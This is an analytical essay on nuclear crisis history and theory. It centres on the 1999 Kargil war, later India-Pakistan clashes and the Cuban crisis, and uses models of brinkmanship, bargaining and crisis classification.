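Four generals made the plan. The most senior was Pervez Musharraf, who had become army chief in October 1998. He later said there had been no need to tell the army's corps commanders.

Pakistan's motives are uncertain. *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella* (Tellis, Fair and Medby, 2001), a RAND study based on Indian and Pakistani sources, lists several likely ones: revenge for Pakistan's defeat in the 1971 war, anger about Siachen and Indian shelling, and a wish to revive the flagging insurgency and exploit Pakistan's newly proven nuclear weapons. Ganguly adds that Pakistan's army wanted to present India with a fait accompli. If Pakistani troops were firmly in place before India noticed them, India would have to attack uphill or accept the loss.

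Pakistan's planners assumed that India would not respond with a much larger war. A CIA memorandum of 8 June 1999, released in the Clinton Library's *Kashmir* (2026), described Pakistan as confident that its nuclear weapons would deter a full-scale invasion. But India's army chief had said publicly earlier that year that nuclear weapons prevent nuclear use but not conventional war. The CIA's analysts thought both sides were underestimating how far the fighting could spread.

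Pakistan also expected foreign governments to help. In 1990, the United States, alarmed by an earlier confrontation over Kashmir, had sent an envoy to calm both sides. The memorandum suggested that Pakistan might have concluded from this that it could safely expand a conflict, because the Americans would step in if they saw clear signs that it was readying nuclear weapons.

Instead, the United States demanded a withdrawal and signaled that it would hold up a $100 million International Monetary Fund loan. China advised both sides to return to their earlier positions. Bruce Riedel, who handled South Asia in Clinton's White House, writes that Musharraf and his colleagues "badly misread" the likely American reaction (Riedel, in *How the 1999 Kargil conflict redefined US-India ties*). Their mistake was less foolish than it looks now, because Indian diplomats had not expected American support either.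 India's deputy ambassador in Washington at the time recalls in Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton* that the new American position surprised both countries.

How much Sharif knew is still disputed. Shamshad Ahmad, then the top civil servant in Pakistan's foreign ministry, says the army told neither him nor the prime minister when the infiltration began. In Kashmir Times' *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret*, he recalls that they heard rumours during a visit to Sri Lanka and demanded a briefing, and that Sharif looked shocked when they got it on 17 May. Musharraf maintained that Sharif had known, and each side had a reason to blame the other for a defeat.

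Ahmad's account would excuse Sharif for starting the war but not for what he then told Vajpayee. By telephone on 24 and 28 May, after the generals had briefed him on the 17th, Sharif assured Vajpayee that the Pakistani army was not involved. Either the generals had misled Sharif at the briefing or he was misleading Vajpayee.

Secrecy helped the operation achieve surprise, but it meant nobody outside a small group of officers could challenge their assumptions. The Pakistanis whom Tellis and colleagues interviewed or read after the war drew the same lesson, and wanted broader review of such operations in future and better assessment of how other countries would react.

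### India fights on its own side of the line

On 5 May an Indian patrol disappeared while checking two local informants' report of intruders. Indian commanders first estimated about 100 intruders, but by the end of the month they had raised the figure to well over 800. Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants, but most belonged to the Northern Light Infantry, a Pakistani force. India's first assaults went straight uphill against prepared positions, and many soldiers died.

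Vajpayee's government then ordered air strikes, which began on 26 May, but forbade pilots to cross the Line of Control. By 28 May India had lost two jets and a helicopter, but the government kept the restriction.

On the night of 26 May, Indian intelligence intercepted a telephone call between Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of general staff. The call showed that the army had planned the operation. India shared transcripts of this and a later call with foreign governments and, through a private channel, with Sharif. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood describes these contacts in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood 2026). The two prime ministers kept talking throughout the war, and on 12 June Pakistan's foreign minister flew to Delhi to propose a ceasefire and a joint review of where the Line of Control ran. India refused to negotiate until the intruders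 had gone.

The second half of June went better for India. Its troops used more artillery, and between 14 and 16 June they captured two positions that overlooked the supply route to Siachen. An accident could still have changed the war. On 24 June Indian fighter-bombers may have come within moments of bombing a place where Sharif and Musharraf were visiting troops, without knowing the two men were there.

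### The fourth of July at Blair House

Sharif telephoned Clinton on 2 July and asked him to intervene. Clinton replied that Pakistan would first have to agree to withdraw, immediately and without conditions. Sharif called again the next day to say he was coming. He brought his wife and children, which made Riedel wonder whether he expected to be able to go home.

Clinton and Sharif met on 4 July at Blair House, the president's guest house in Washington. Clinton's advisers had prepared two press statements, one praising Sharif for making peace and the other blaming him for the war and its consequences. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recalls that the advisers meant Sharif to choose between the two (Talbott (2004), in *Back from nuclear brink*). Sharif wanted a ceasefire followed by American-sponsored talks on Kashmir, which neither statement offered.

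For much of the meeting, only Riedel was in the room with the two leaders. Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew his army was preparing nuclear-armed missiles, then threatened to release the hostile statement with an added passage on Pakistan's support for terrorists in Afghanistan and India. They took a break after about 90 minutes, and Sharif then accepted a revised version of the friendly statement.

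Clinton's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999) promised "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control. In return, Clinton would take a "personal interest" in reviving talks between India and Pakistan once the line was restored. This small concession gave Sharif something to show people at home. On 12 July he called on the fighters to withdraw, still describing them as independent militants. The war ended on 26 July, and Musharraf's army overthrew Sharif in October.

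### Was Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons?

Most of the evidence comes from Riedel. In 2002 the Mail & Guardian quoted him as saying that on 3 July "disturbing evidence" had arrived that Pakistan was preparing its arsenal for possible deployment. In 2015, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he added that the CIA had reported this in Clinton's top-secret daily brief on the morning of the meeting and that the intelligence was "very compelling". Talbott also remembers the reports but describes the first more cautiously, as indicating that Pakistan "might be" preparing its forces.

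Riedel notes in a 2009 reprint of his own account, *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House*, that Talbott's version is entirely consistent with his. This is good evidence that the reports existed but weaker evidence that they were right, because both men relied on the same intelligence, which the government has not published.

"Preparing for deployment" could also mean several things. Sood thinks American satellites may have detected activity at a missile test range and at an air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. Satellite photographs can show that a launcher has left its garage, but usually not whether crews have fitted a warhead, which Pakistan normally stored separately.

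Pakistani leaders deny the story in different ways. Sharif told Clinton that he had not ordered such preparations and was against them. Musharraf denied that the army had moved any nuclear weapons, and wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. His account of Kargil is not very reliable, because he also claimed that Kashmiri militants made the first incursions, for which Ganguly finds little or no evidence.

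The United States is unlikely to have invented the threat to force a withdrawal, although some Pakistani newspapers reported that it had. According to passages from Riedel's account in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he advised Clinton to raise the matter only when Sharif was away from his aides, whereas publishing it would have put more pressure on Pakistan. Clinton could have been bluffing in private, but Talbott describes him as alarmed by the reports before the meeting.

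Sharif's denial and the American reports could both be true. Talbott thought Sharif was genuinely surprised by Clinton's question. If so, the army may have been preparing nuclear missiles without telling the prime minister, who was supposed to hold final authority over their use. No broken sensor or faulty lock appears in these accounts, and better locks would not have helped Sharif if the army had kept the codes.

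The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa wrote in a 2000 book that India had raised the readiness of its nuclear forces, so that crews could fit some bombs to aircraft or missiles at short notice. India denied moving nuclear weapons. Chengappa's account depends on what officials told him, and no published document confirms it. If it is true, each side's preparations could have been a response to the other's.

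The CIA's papers from June are a different kind of evidence, because analysts wrote them during the war to inform officials, not to defend reputations afterwards. The analysts mainly worried about a larger conventional war. On 12 June the agency reported that Indian garrisons along the western border were preparing to shift quickly from defence to attack. It expected India to keep operations near the Line of Control at first. If India failed to retake the heights and its casualties mounted, Vajpayee would come under pressure to attack elsewhere, especially with an election due in September. India might also seize Pakistani territory to trade for the heights. The analysts warned that the two countries "could miscalculate and inadvertently begin a war before they are ready".

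Their memorandum of 8 June also suggests a reason for the activity that alarmed the White House in July. Pakistan might have readied missiles where American satellites could see them, to get Clinton involved. But the analysts thought India could also detect such a signal and might attack the weapons before diplomats could act. Pakistan's army could also have been taking precautions against an Indian invasion. The published evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

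Clinton's comparison with Cuba is therefore hard to justify. Nobody has shown that officers at Kargil had nuclear weapons they could fire without permission, as some Soviet officers in Cuba did. The most plausible route to nuclear use required India to open a second front, Pakistan's army to start losing badly there, and someone in Pakistan to order a strike. India had not opened a second front, and by the time of the Blair House meeting it had less reason to, because its army was winning. On the day of the meeting, it captured Tiger Hill, one of the most important peaks. *How Dangerous Was Kargil?* classes the war among crises in which there were incentives to use nuclear weapons first but leaders could control escalation relatively well.

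Talbott makes a better point when he says that Vajpayee and Sharif did not realise how much danger they were in. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both frightened by the end of the Cuban missile crisis, which made them careful. Sharif may not have known what his own army was doing. The leaders' lack of awareness matters for how well they would have handled a wider war, but it does not show that one was about to begin.

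### Did nuclear weapons cause the war or contain it?

Kapur argues that nuclear weapons encouraged the incursion because escalation seemed possible. This reverses the stability-instability paradox, the idea that mutual deterrence of nuclear war makes smaller wars look safer to start. During the Cold War, NATO worried that the stronger Soviet army might attack Western Europe if nuclear escalation seemed unlikely. But Pakistan is weaker than India, so if escalation seemed unlikely in South Asia, India could answer a raid with a full-scale invasion and win.

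According to the early-2000s figures Kapur used, India had about twice as many active troops and combat aircraft as Pakistan but kept many of them far from the border, so Pakistan could hold its own for the first few weeks. After about three weeks, India could have 25 divisions facing Pakistan's 21, and after six weeks it could have 28. Over several months, this advantage would allow India to capture important territory.

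A serious risk of nuclear escalation makes such an invasion too dangerous for India, so Pakistan can attack on a small scale and expect a limited response. The risk also draws foreign attention to Kashmir, which Pakistan wants. Kapur later repeated both points in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, where he rejects the view that nuclear weapons have stabilised the region.

Other writers think the bomb mattered little, because the plan was older than the tests. The army had wanted to retaliate for Siachen since 1984, and former prime minister Benazir Bhutto said she had turned down a similar proposal. It is hard to believe that the four generals were waiting for Pakistan to test nuclear weapons in May 1998 and for Sharif to unexpectedly make Musharraf army chief that October, because they could not have known that either would happen.

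This refutes the idea that the tests triggered the operation, but Kapur's argument does not depend on that idea. An old plan can look more attractive when the likely punishment becomes smaller. Bhutto's story fits his argument, since a civilian leader had rejected this kind of operation before the tests and the army carried one out after them. But other things had changed too. The army had a new and bolder chief, and the insurgency was weakening. Pakistan had also been close to a usable bomb since about 1990, so the tests confirmed a capability that India already took seriously.

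Ganguly asks why India did not widen the war. In 1965 it had answered a Pakistani attack in Kashmir by sending its army across the international border towards Lahore. In 1999 it had the forces to do something similar, and its leaders felt betrayed and faced an election. Ganguly doubts that fear of foreign opinion could have outweighed the anger at home. He also doubts that American diplomacy explains how the war ended, because the fighting continued after Washington intervened. He concludes that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons was the main reason for India's restraint, but acknowledges that he is inferring this without clear public statements by Indian leaders.

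Ganguly dismisses foreign opinion too quickly. India's deputy ambassador recalled that Americans warned him everywhere he went that India must not cross the Line of Control. India obeyed that limit and won more diplomatic support over Kashmir than it had expected. From mid-June, it was also succeeding on the battlefield without crossing the line. If the Indian assaults had kept failing, Vajpayee might have chosen differently, and historians would have a much better test of Ganguly's theory.

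Pakistani leaders said afterwards that their nuclear weapons had stopped India from crossing the Line of Control. *The India-Pakistan Conflict* points out that the army had a motive to believe this, because otherwise it would have to admit that its prized weapons had no military use. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, gave better evidence because he was on the Indian side. He said that in the next crisis, in 2002, he and his colleagues had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border, but doubted it would carry out the threat.

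Kapur and Ganguly largely describe the same effect from opposite sides. If Pakistan's bomb made India reluctant to invade, it also made a limited attack on India safer for Pakistan. Old grievances best explain what the generals wanted. Nuclear weapons probably help explain why they thought they could get it at little risk, though no document from the planning of the operation has confirmed this.

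### Have the limits of 1999 held?

Sood argues that Indian and Pakistani leaders have been much more restrained in their nuclear words and actions than Western commentators believe. At Kargil, the best-known threat came from Shamshad Ahmad, who said at the end of May that Pakistan would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". Within two days, a Pakistani spokesman said Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons. Sood thinks the remark was for a domestic audience, but Ganguly treats it as a veiled nuclear threat that Indian policymakers understood.

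Sood's argument usefully corrects accounts that portray South Asia as constantly close to disaster. But he judges only how leaders behaved once the first violence was over, not what caused each crisis. At Kargil, one nuclear-armed state's army started the violence by deliberately attacking another's territory. Sood, a former Indian envoy for disarmament, also relies partly on conversations with Indian officials and judges India's conduct more generously than Pakistan's.

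The 1999 limits on conventional fighting weakened in later crises. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. The Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, sent 12 aircraft to bomb what India called a training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan and outside Kashmir. Pakistan sent aircraft in response the next day, and an Indian pilot came down on the Pakistani side. Pakistan returned him on 1 March.

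In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a tourist town in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites it linked to militants, including the headquarters of two groups in Pakistan's Punjab province. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 31 civilians and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft. The two countries then attacked each other with drones and missiles for three nights. On 10 May India struck nine military airfields, and a ceasefire began that afternoon.

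| | 1999 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian targets | Pakistani troops on India's side of the Line of Control | An alleged militant camp inside Pakistan | Militant sites, then airfields and air defences across Pakistan |
| Main weapons | Infantry, artillery, and aircraft on India's side of the line | Aircraft that crossed into Pakistan | Cruise missiles, guided bombs and drones |
| Length of fighting | Nearly 12 weeks | Two days | 87 hours |
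| Outside mediation | A month of American pressure, ending in a summit | Urgent American calls to both sides | American calls in the last day or so, though India says it agreed the ceasefire directly with Pakistan |

Some limits have held. Neither country has sent an army across the international border or used a nuclear weapon, and in 2025 aircraft stayed in their own airspace after the first night. But keeping aircraft at home limits the fighting much less when a missile can hit an airfield deep inside the other country.

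Nuclear signalling has not increased steadily with the level of violence. In 2019 Pakistan publicised a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and its foreign secretary told Western ambassadors that India had moved a missile unit towards the border. Sood points out that the shortest-range Indian missile of that type carried only conventional warheads by then, so the report may have described an ordinary deployment. Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, recalled that it took a few hours to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects this account is somewhat exaggerated, but officials on both sides had told the Americans they were worried.

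According to Sood, neither government made nuclear threats in 2025, even though the fighting was the heaviest of any crisis since Kargil. The one exception was a report that Pakistan was about to convene its nuclear authority, and its defence minister denied that any meeting had been held. This supports Sood's claim about nuclear restraint, but that restraint did not keep the two countries from bombing each other's military bases.

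Mediators also have less time. In 1999 Clinton wrote to both prime ministers in early June and met Sharif a month later. On 8 May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next evening he phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation, and within hours India was attacking Pakistani airfields.

Ganguly and Warren (2025), in *Escalation Risks Rising?*, think India has probably concluded that it must strike military targets from the start of the next war, which would increase the risk of Pakistani miscalculation. After its first strikes in 2025, India could tell Pakistan that it had hit no military sites and would stop there if Pakistan did, but it could not say this if it began a war by attacking Pakistan's air defences.

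## How can leaders who do not want war come close to it?

Leaders who do not want war can come close to it by repeatedly accepting small risks of war to get something else. They can also mistake a rival's precautions for preparations to attack, distrust a rival's promises, or believe that nuclear weapons make a small war safe. Nobody has shown that an American, Soviet, Indian or Pakistani leader wanted a nuclear war in 1962, 1983 or 1999, but each of these mechanisms helps explain at least one of the crises in those years.

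### Brinkmanship

When two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a missile base or a mountain road, because carrying out the threat would be suicide. The American economist Thomas Schelling offered a way round this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still choose a blockade or a limited war, which everyone knows could escalate beyond their control. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

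Thomas Schelling imagined two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, because both would fall. But one of them can step onto loose gravel, where a slip would drag both over, and frighten the other into giving way. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba worked partly like this, because it raised the chance that some captain or pilot would start a fight that neither leader wanted.

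Even leaders who are not reckless can engage in brinkmanship. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a crisis as a series of terrible choices in which a state can either quit or hang on a little longer, hoping its rival will quit first. He compares this to an auction in which the bids are risks of disaster. The state willing to run the greater risk wins, but both states face the risk until the loser drops out.

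If both governments knew from the start which of them would hold out longer, the less determined one would not compete and there would be no crisis. Brinkmanship crises therefore happen when each side thinks it may be the more determined. While neither backs down, each learns that the other is more stubborn than it had thought, but by then the risk of war has grown.

Strategists still recommend Schelling's threat. In August 2026, the US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), presented it as a way to make American efforts to deter China credible again.

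### How small risks add up

Suppose a state can either back down or hold firm for another round. Holding firm carries a risk *r* of a war that would cost *L*. If war does not break out, there is a chance *q* that the rival yields a prize *V*. If backing down costs nothing, holding firm is worthwhile when

(1 − r)qV > rL.

If the prize is worth 1, war is a loss of 100, and the rival has an even chance of giving way, a leader expects to gain from running a risk r of war when 0.5(1 − r) > 100r, which means any risk below about 0.5 per cent. This leader is fairly cautious, since he would turn down a 1 per cent risk of war for an even chance of winning. But if he runs a 0.5 per cent risk 20 times, the overall chance of war is about 9.5 per cent.

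The 20 rounds could belong to one long confrontation or to several crises over decades. If the rival really gives way half the time, a single crisis will usually end within a round or two and carry only about a 1 per cent risk of war. The danger is much greater if the leader has misjudged a rival who will not yield. Each refusal should lower his estimate of the chance of success. Once he puts it at one in ten, for example, the largest risk worth running falls to 0.1 per cent. But a leader who keeps expecting the rival to give way next time will go on accepting the higher risk.

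Backing down usually costs something too, and Powell includes this cost. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk it would run if it were sure to win by doing so:

resolve = (w + s) / (w + d),

where *w* is the value of winning, *s* the cost of giving way and *d* the cost of disaster. With a prize of 1, a disaster of 100 and no cost for giving way, resolve is about 1 per cent. If giving way would cost 4, perhaps because the leader has made public promises, resolve rises to about 5 per cent, although the prize is no bigger. Kennedy's public warning in September 1962 probably had this effect, because it made it harder for him to tolerate the missiles once they were in Cuba.

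States normally run less risk than their resolve would allow. In a hypothetical example from Powell, a state whose resolve would allow a 10 per cent risk runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding out longer would add danger and only slightly improve its chance of winning. No one can measure a real leader's resolve this precisely.

### Why locks remove only part of the risk

Several dangers contribute to *r*. Perfect locks and perfectly safe warheads would eliminate accidental explosions and unauthorised use. But they would not stop a leader who orders a nuclear strike because a fight over a ship or an airfield has grown, because he believes a false warning, or because he reacts to an attack more violently than he had planned.

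Suppose the chance of war in each round, *r*, is 0.4 per cent, and half of it comes from accidents and unauthorised use. Perfect locks and safe warheads would cut *r* to 0.2 per cent. The chance of war over 20 rounds would then fall from 7.7 to 3.9 per cent.

That is a large improvement, but it assumes that leaders keep behaving as before. The leader in the example would still accept a risk of up to 0.5 per cent, so he could now take a bolder step. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's related result that if crises become dangerous more quickly, states drop out sooner and the total risk stays the same. By the same reasoning, if each day of a crisis becomes safer, states may hold out longer.

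This would cancel out the benefit of locks only if leaders knew how dangerous the weapons had been. In 1962 Washington did not know that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so locks on those torpedoes would not have made Kennedy any bolder. The benefit could be smaller in a later crisis, when leaders have come to rely on the weapons being secure.

### Chance and choice

Schelling's theory raises the question of what is left to chance if a nuclear war needs someone to order it and no rational leader would. Schelling thought the uncertainty had to come from something outside the control of the leader making the threat. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that it can also come from the leader's own mind.

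They point out that an accident does not start a nuclear war by itself. Even if a weapon exploded by mistake, the other side would still have to decide whether to retaliate. In their version of the cliff metaphor, a climber who slips lands on a ledge and can still choose to climb back up or jump.

They divide the sources of risk into accidents, a leader's loss of self-control, and loss of control over other people. Loss of self-control is their main addition to the theory. They cite research showing that anger makes people play down risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious. The desire for revenge can make a threat of retaliation believable even if retaliation would achieve nothing. During the 1973 Middle East war, after Washington warned Moscow not to send troops, Dobrynin replied that Soviet leaders "have become so angry, they want troops".

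This kind of anger is hard to fake. President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam's leaders to think he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything. In October 1969 he sent bombers with nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace to convince them. A senior Vietnamese diplomat later said that his side had not believed it, because American troops were withdrawing and Nixon's "stick" was getting smaller.

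Leaders can lose control of what others do in two ways. Their own officers may act without permission, as the Soviet officers who shot down Major Anderson's U-2 did. Or a leader may start a limited war and unknowingly cross a line that the enemy is prepared to defend with nuclear weapons. The enemy then decides whether there will be a nuclear war.

Pauly and McDermott describe the Cuban crisis better than Schelling does. Anderson's death was outside Kennedy's control, but Kennedy chose to wait, and another president might have ordered an attack. Their evidence is weaker on how often leaders lose control of themselves. Several of their examples are ancient sieges or massacres by angry soldiers, which are poor evidence about a head of government who has advisers and a few hours to think. Fear can also make leaders more careful, as it seems to have done in 1962. Psychology gives good reason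 to think that *r* is above zero whenever people control nuclear weapons, but it does not show how large *r* is.

### The security dilemma and misperception

Unlike brinkmanship, in which at least one side is trying to make the other give way, a security dilemma can arise even if both sides want only to be safe. One state's defensive steps make another state feel less safe. The second state then arms or alerts its forces, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. In November 1983, Perroots decided not to recommend an American alert that could have started such a spiral.

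The extreme case is fear of surprise attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small chance of attack could multiply because each side fears what the other fears, even if both sides reason correctly and understand their situation. I may have no wish to attack you, but if I think you are afraid of me, I have a reason to expect you to attack. You can reason the same way about me. The pressure to attack first is much weaker when both sides have secure second-strike forces.

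The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see a rival government as more united and disciplined than it is, a mistake that makes such fears worse. They know their own government is full of disagreements and errors, and they assume the rival knows this too. A stray aircraft therefore looks like a blunder to the government that sent it and like part of a plan to the government that detects it. Washington's reaction to Anderson's death and Khrushchev's reaction to Maultsby's flight over Siberia both fit this pattern.

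Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the security dilemma does not explain war by itself. If a government can see that its new weapons will provoke an attack, it can hold back or offer a deal. If it cannot see this, it has made a mistake, and we still need to know why the two governments did not correct it by talking. This is a fair objection, but in 1983 Western leaders did not know that the exercise had caused any alarm, so they had no reason to offer reassurance.

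### Private information and the commitment problem

Fearon asks why states ever fight, since war harms both sides and there should normally be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would do each of them damage worth 20. Each can then expect to gain 30 from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gave each of them more than 30.

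One reason is private information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and has a reason to exaggerate both. In the example, a state that would win 80 wars out of 100 could insist on at least 60, but a weaker state could bluff by demanding the same. Before Kargil, the Indian army chief publicly warned that conventional war was still possible. Pakistan's planners could not easily judge how seriously to take this, because a country that intended to give way would have had good reason to say the same.

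The other main answer is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a side that will grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose that in ten years one of the two states would win 95 wars out of 100. It could then insist on at least 75, leaving its rival with 25 or less, but the rival can expect 30 from fighting now. If the rival cares mainly about the long run, it may prefer a preventive attack to a promise that no court or police force can enforce. The Soviet fear of a growing American lead in 1983 was of this kind.

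Fearon considers a third answer, that some things cannot be divided, such as a throne that two princes both claim. He finds this less convincing because governments can usually take turns or offer compensation. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems.

Nuclear weapons make it harder to explain why leaders come close to war. The harm from a nuclear war would far outweigh almost anything in dispute, so nearly any settlement would be better. But this also means that a state can gain more by convincing its rival that it will not compromise, and brinkmanship is a way to do that.

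Fearon deliberately excludes from his theory cases where leaders expect to gain from a war while others suffer the harm, although he thinks these cases are very important in practice. Kargil is a good example, because the soldiers whom the four generals sent into the mountains suffered most of the harm.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance can make the balance at lower levels of violence less stable. This idea, known as the stability-instability paradox, may help explain why Pakistan's generals thought the Kargil operation was safe.

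However, India acted as though nuclear war was possible. Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, recount that when India's army chief told Prime Minister Vajpayee that he might have to open a second front, Vajpayee looked shocked and replied, "they have a nuclear bomb!" They also ask why Pakistan withdrew when it could have opened other fronts to draw Indian troops away. The paradox predicts more conventional fighting than either government was willing to risk.

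This supports Kapur's view that the danger of escalation, not its absence, protected Pakistan.

### Four types of nuclear crisis

Bell and Macdonald think scholars disagree about nuclear crises partly because they are describing different kinds. They classify each crisis by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and by its controllability, meaning how far leaders themselves can decide the level of escalation. A controllable crisis can still end in nuclear war if leaders deliberately choose each step.

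A crisis counts as having first-use incentives if it meets two conditions. At least one side must lack a secure second-strike capability or have a policy of using nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. At least one leader must also believe that using them first could bring substantial political benefits. Bell and Macdonald judge controllability by how firmly leaders control their weapons, how clear each side's red lines are, how likely conventional and nuclear forces are to run into each other, and how well the two governments can communicate.

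| Type | First-use incentives | Controllability | Likeliest route to nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Low | High | Unlikely by any route | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | High | High | A leader orders it, usually after conventional fighting has grown | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Low | Low | Events get out of the leaders' control | Cuba, 1962 |
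| Firestorm | High | Low | Either a deliberate order or loss of control, possibly with little warning | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

The Cuban missile crisis scored badly on all four tests of controllability. Officers had nuclear weapons they could physically fire without permission, neither leader knew the other's limits, American ships hunted submarines that carried nuclear torpedoes, and messages took hours to arrive.

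The case for calling Kargil controllable is weaker. The fighting stayed in a small area far from either side's nuclear forces, and the two governments kept talking, with American help. Bell and Macdonald also say that Pakistan's red lines were fairly clear and that India avoided crossing them. But they acknowledge that Pakistan's looser command system made the crisis less controllable. Sharif, the prime minister, may not have known that his army was preparing nuclear missiles. If so, Vajpayee and perhaps Musharraf could control the crisis, but Sharif, who was supposed to make Pakistan's decisions, had much less control over it.

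### The dispute over the Cuban coding

The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, but Bell and Macdonald find that it had little incentive to strike first, because some Soviet weapons would probably have survived to hit American cities. They note that Kennedy doubted the value of superiority, saying during the crisis, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway."

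As Green, Long and colleagues argue in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, this underestimates the temptation to strike first. In 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House official, helped draft a plan for low-flying American bombers to destroy the Soviet nuclear force in a surprise attack. Soviet bombers were on low alert, and American intelligence knew where the Soviet long-range weapons were. Kaysen later recalled that only six or seven Soviet missiles were operational at the time and that "we had a highly confident first strike".

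Green and colleagues also distrust the recollections of Kennedy's former advisers, who said 20 years later that nuclear superiority had hardly mattered. By then, the advisers were publicly opposing a new arms build-up. Kennedy's earlier remarks suggest that he thought superiority did matter. In June 1961 he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that striking first with nuclear weapons would be such an advantage that the United States could not risk waiting if Soviet forces attacked, even without using nuclear weapons. Two weeks before the Cuban crisis, he came close to the reasoning behind a preventive attack when he suggested that it might be better to have a confrontation over Berlin soon, while the military balance still favoured the United States.

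If these objections are right, the Cuban missile crisis had strong first-use incentives as well as low controllability, which would make it a firestorm. The critics prefer a scheme with three types of crisis. They think states always have some political incentive to use a few nuclear weapons rather than accept a terrible defeat. A crisis becomes more dangerous if events can also get out of control, and most dangerous if striking first also brings a military advantage. The critics add that the conventional balance never settles a nuclear crisis by itself, because the losing side could always escalate.

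Bell and Macdonald, replying to Green and colleagues, agree that the United States had nuclear superiority but disagree about how much superiority creates an incentive to attack. In their view, an attack that would probably leave several American cities in ruins was not attractive enough, and grouping Cuba with a crisis with North Korea would be misleading. They doubt that Kaysen's plan had much effect on actual war planning, and they give more weight to what Kennedy said during the crisis than to what he had said about Berlin. They add that if political incentives to use nuclear weapons are always present, they cannot help distinguish one crisis from another.

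The reply is persuasive about Kennedy, who behaved in October 1962 as if even one surviving missile was too many. It is less persuasive about the Soviet side. Bell and Macdonald argue that Moscow faced little pressure to "use them or lose them" because some of its weapons would survive an American attack. But if American officials thought they might destroy nearly all of the Soviet arsenal, Soviet commanders had reason to fear the same. How we classify the best-documented nuclear crisis therefore depends on judgements about what a few leaders believed, which will be harder to make for crises with fewer records.

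### Why 1983 fits poorly

Bell and Macdonald do not classify Able Archer, and it is not clear how to classify it under their rules. Both sides had policies that could give them a reason to use nuclear weapons first. NATO planned to do so if it was losing a conventional war, and the exercise rehearsed this. Soviet doctrine favoured striking first if NATO seemed about to strike. But the rules also require at least one leader to have believed that using nuclear weapons first would bring benefits in that crisis, and there is almost no evidence that anyone did.

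The evidence on controllability is mixed too. Soviet leaders kept tight control of their nuclear weapons, and a direct communications link had connected Washington and Moscow since 1963. But neither government could be sure what the other would take as the start of an attack, and the link was little help in calming Moscow when Washington did not know that Moscow might be alarmed.

If we score first-use incentives as high and controllability as low, NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise counts as a firestorm. Bell and Macdonald expect the participants in a firestorm to be deeply afraid and to know that the first blows might be nuclear. But Western leaders hardly noticed the exercise, and the Politburo did not discuss it at its meetings that month. If we score the incentives as low instead, Able Archer counts as a brinkmanship crisis. But NATO was not using the exercise to force a concession, and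 its leaders did not know they were raising the risk of war.

The table's main problem is that it gives each crisis a single place, while in 1983 the two sides may have been in quite different situations. Bell and Macdonald recognise that adversaries can assess a crisis differently, and suggest this as a subject for further research. Scoring a crisis again as it develops would also help, since an American alert on 5 November could have raised the first-use incentives.

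The worked example has the same limitation. Its cautious leader turns down any risk above 0.5 per cent because he knows the risk and compares it with the prize. In 1983, NATO's leaders did not know that their exercise might carry a risk of war, so even a very cautious leader would have had no reason to stop it.

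## Does the absence of nuclear war show that the crises were safe?

The absence of nuclear war does not show that the crises were safe. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945, so the average crisis probably did not carry a very high risk of nuclear use. But we can hardly tell from this record whether the risk was one in 1,000 or one in 100, and a single crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis, could still have been extremely dangerous.

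### Caution or luck?

In *“On the brink”—really?*, the French strategist Tertrais (2017) examined dozens of alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since the bombing of Nagasaki, and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He thinks luck isn't needed to explain the absence of nuclear war because, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons behaved prudently. Much of the evidence fits this view. Kennedy held back after Soviet forces shot down Anderson's plane, Vajpayee kept his pilots on India's side of the Line of Control, and in 1979 and 1980 officers checked their computers' warnings against other sensors.

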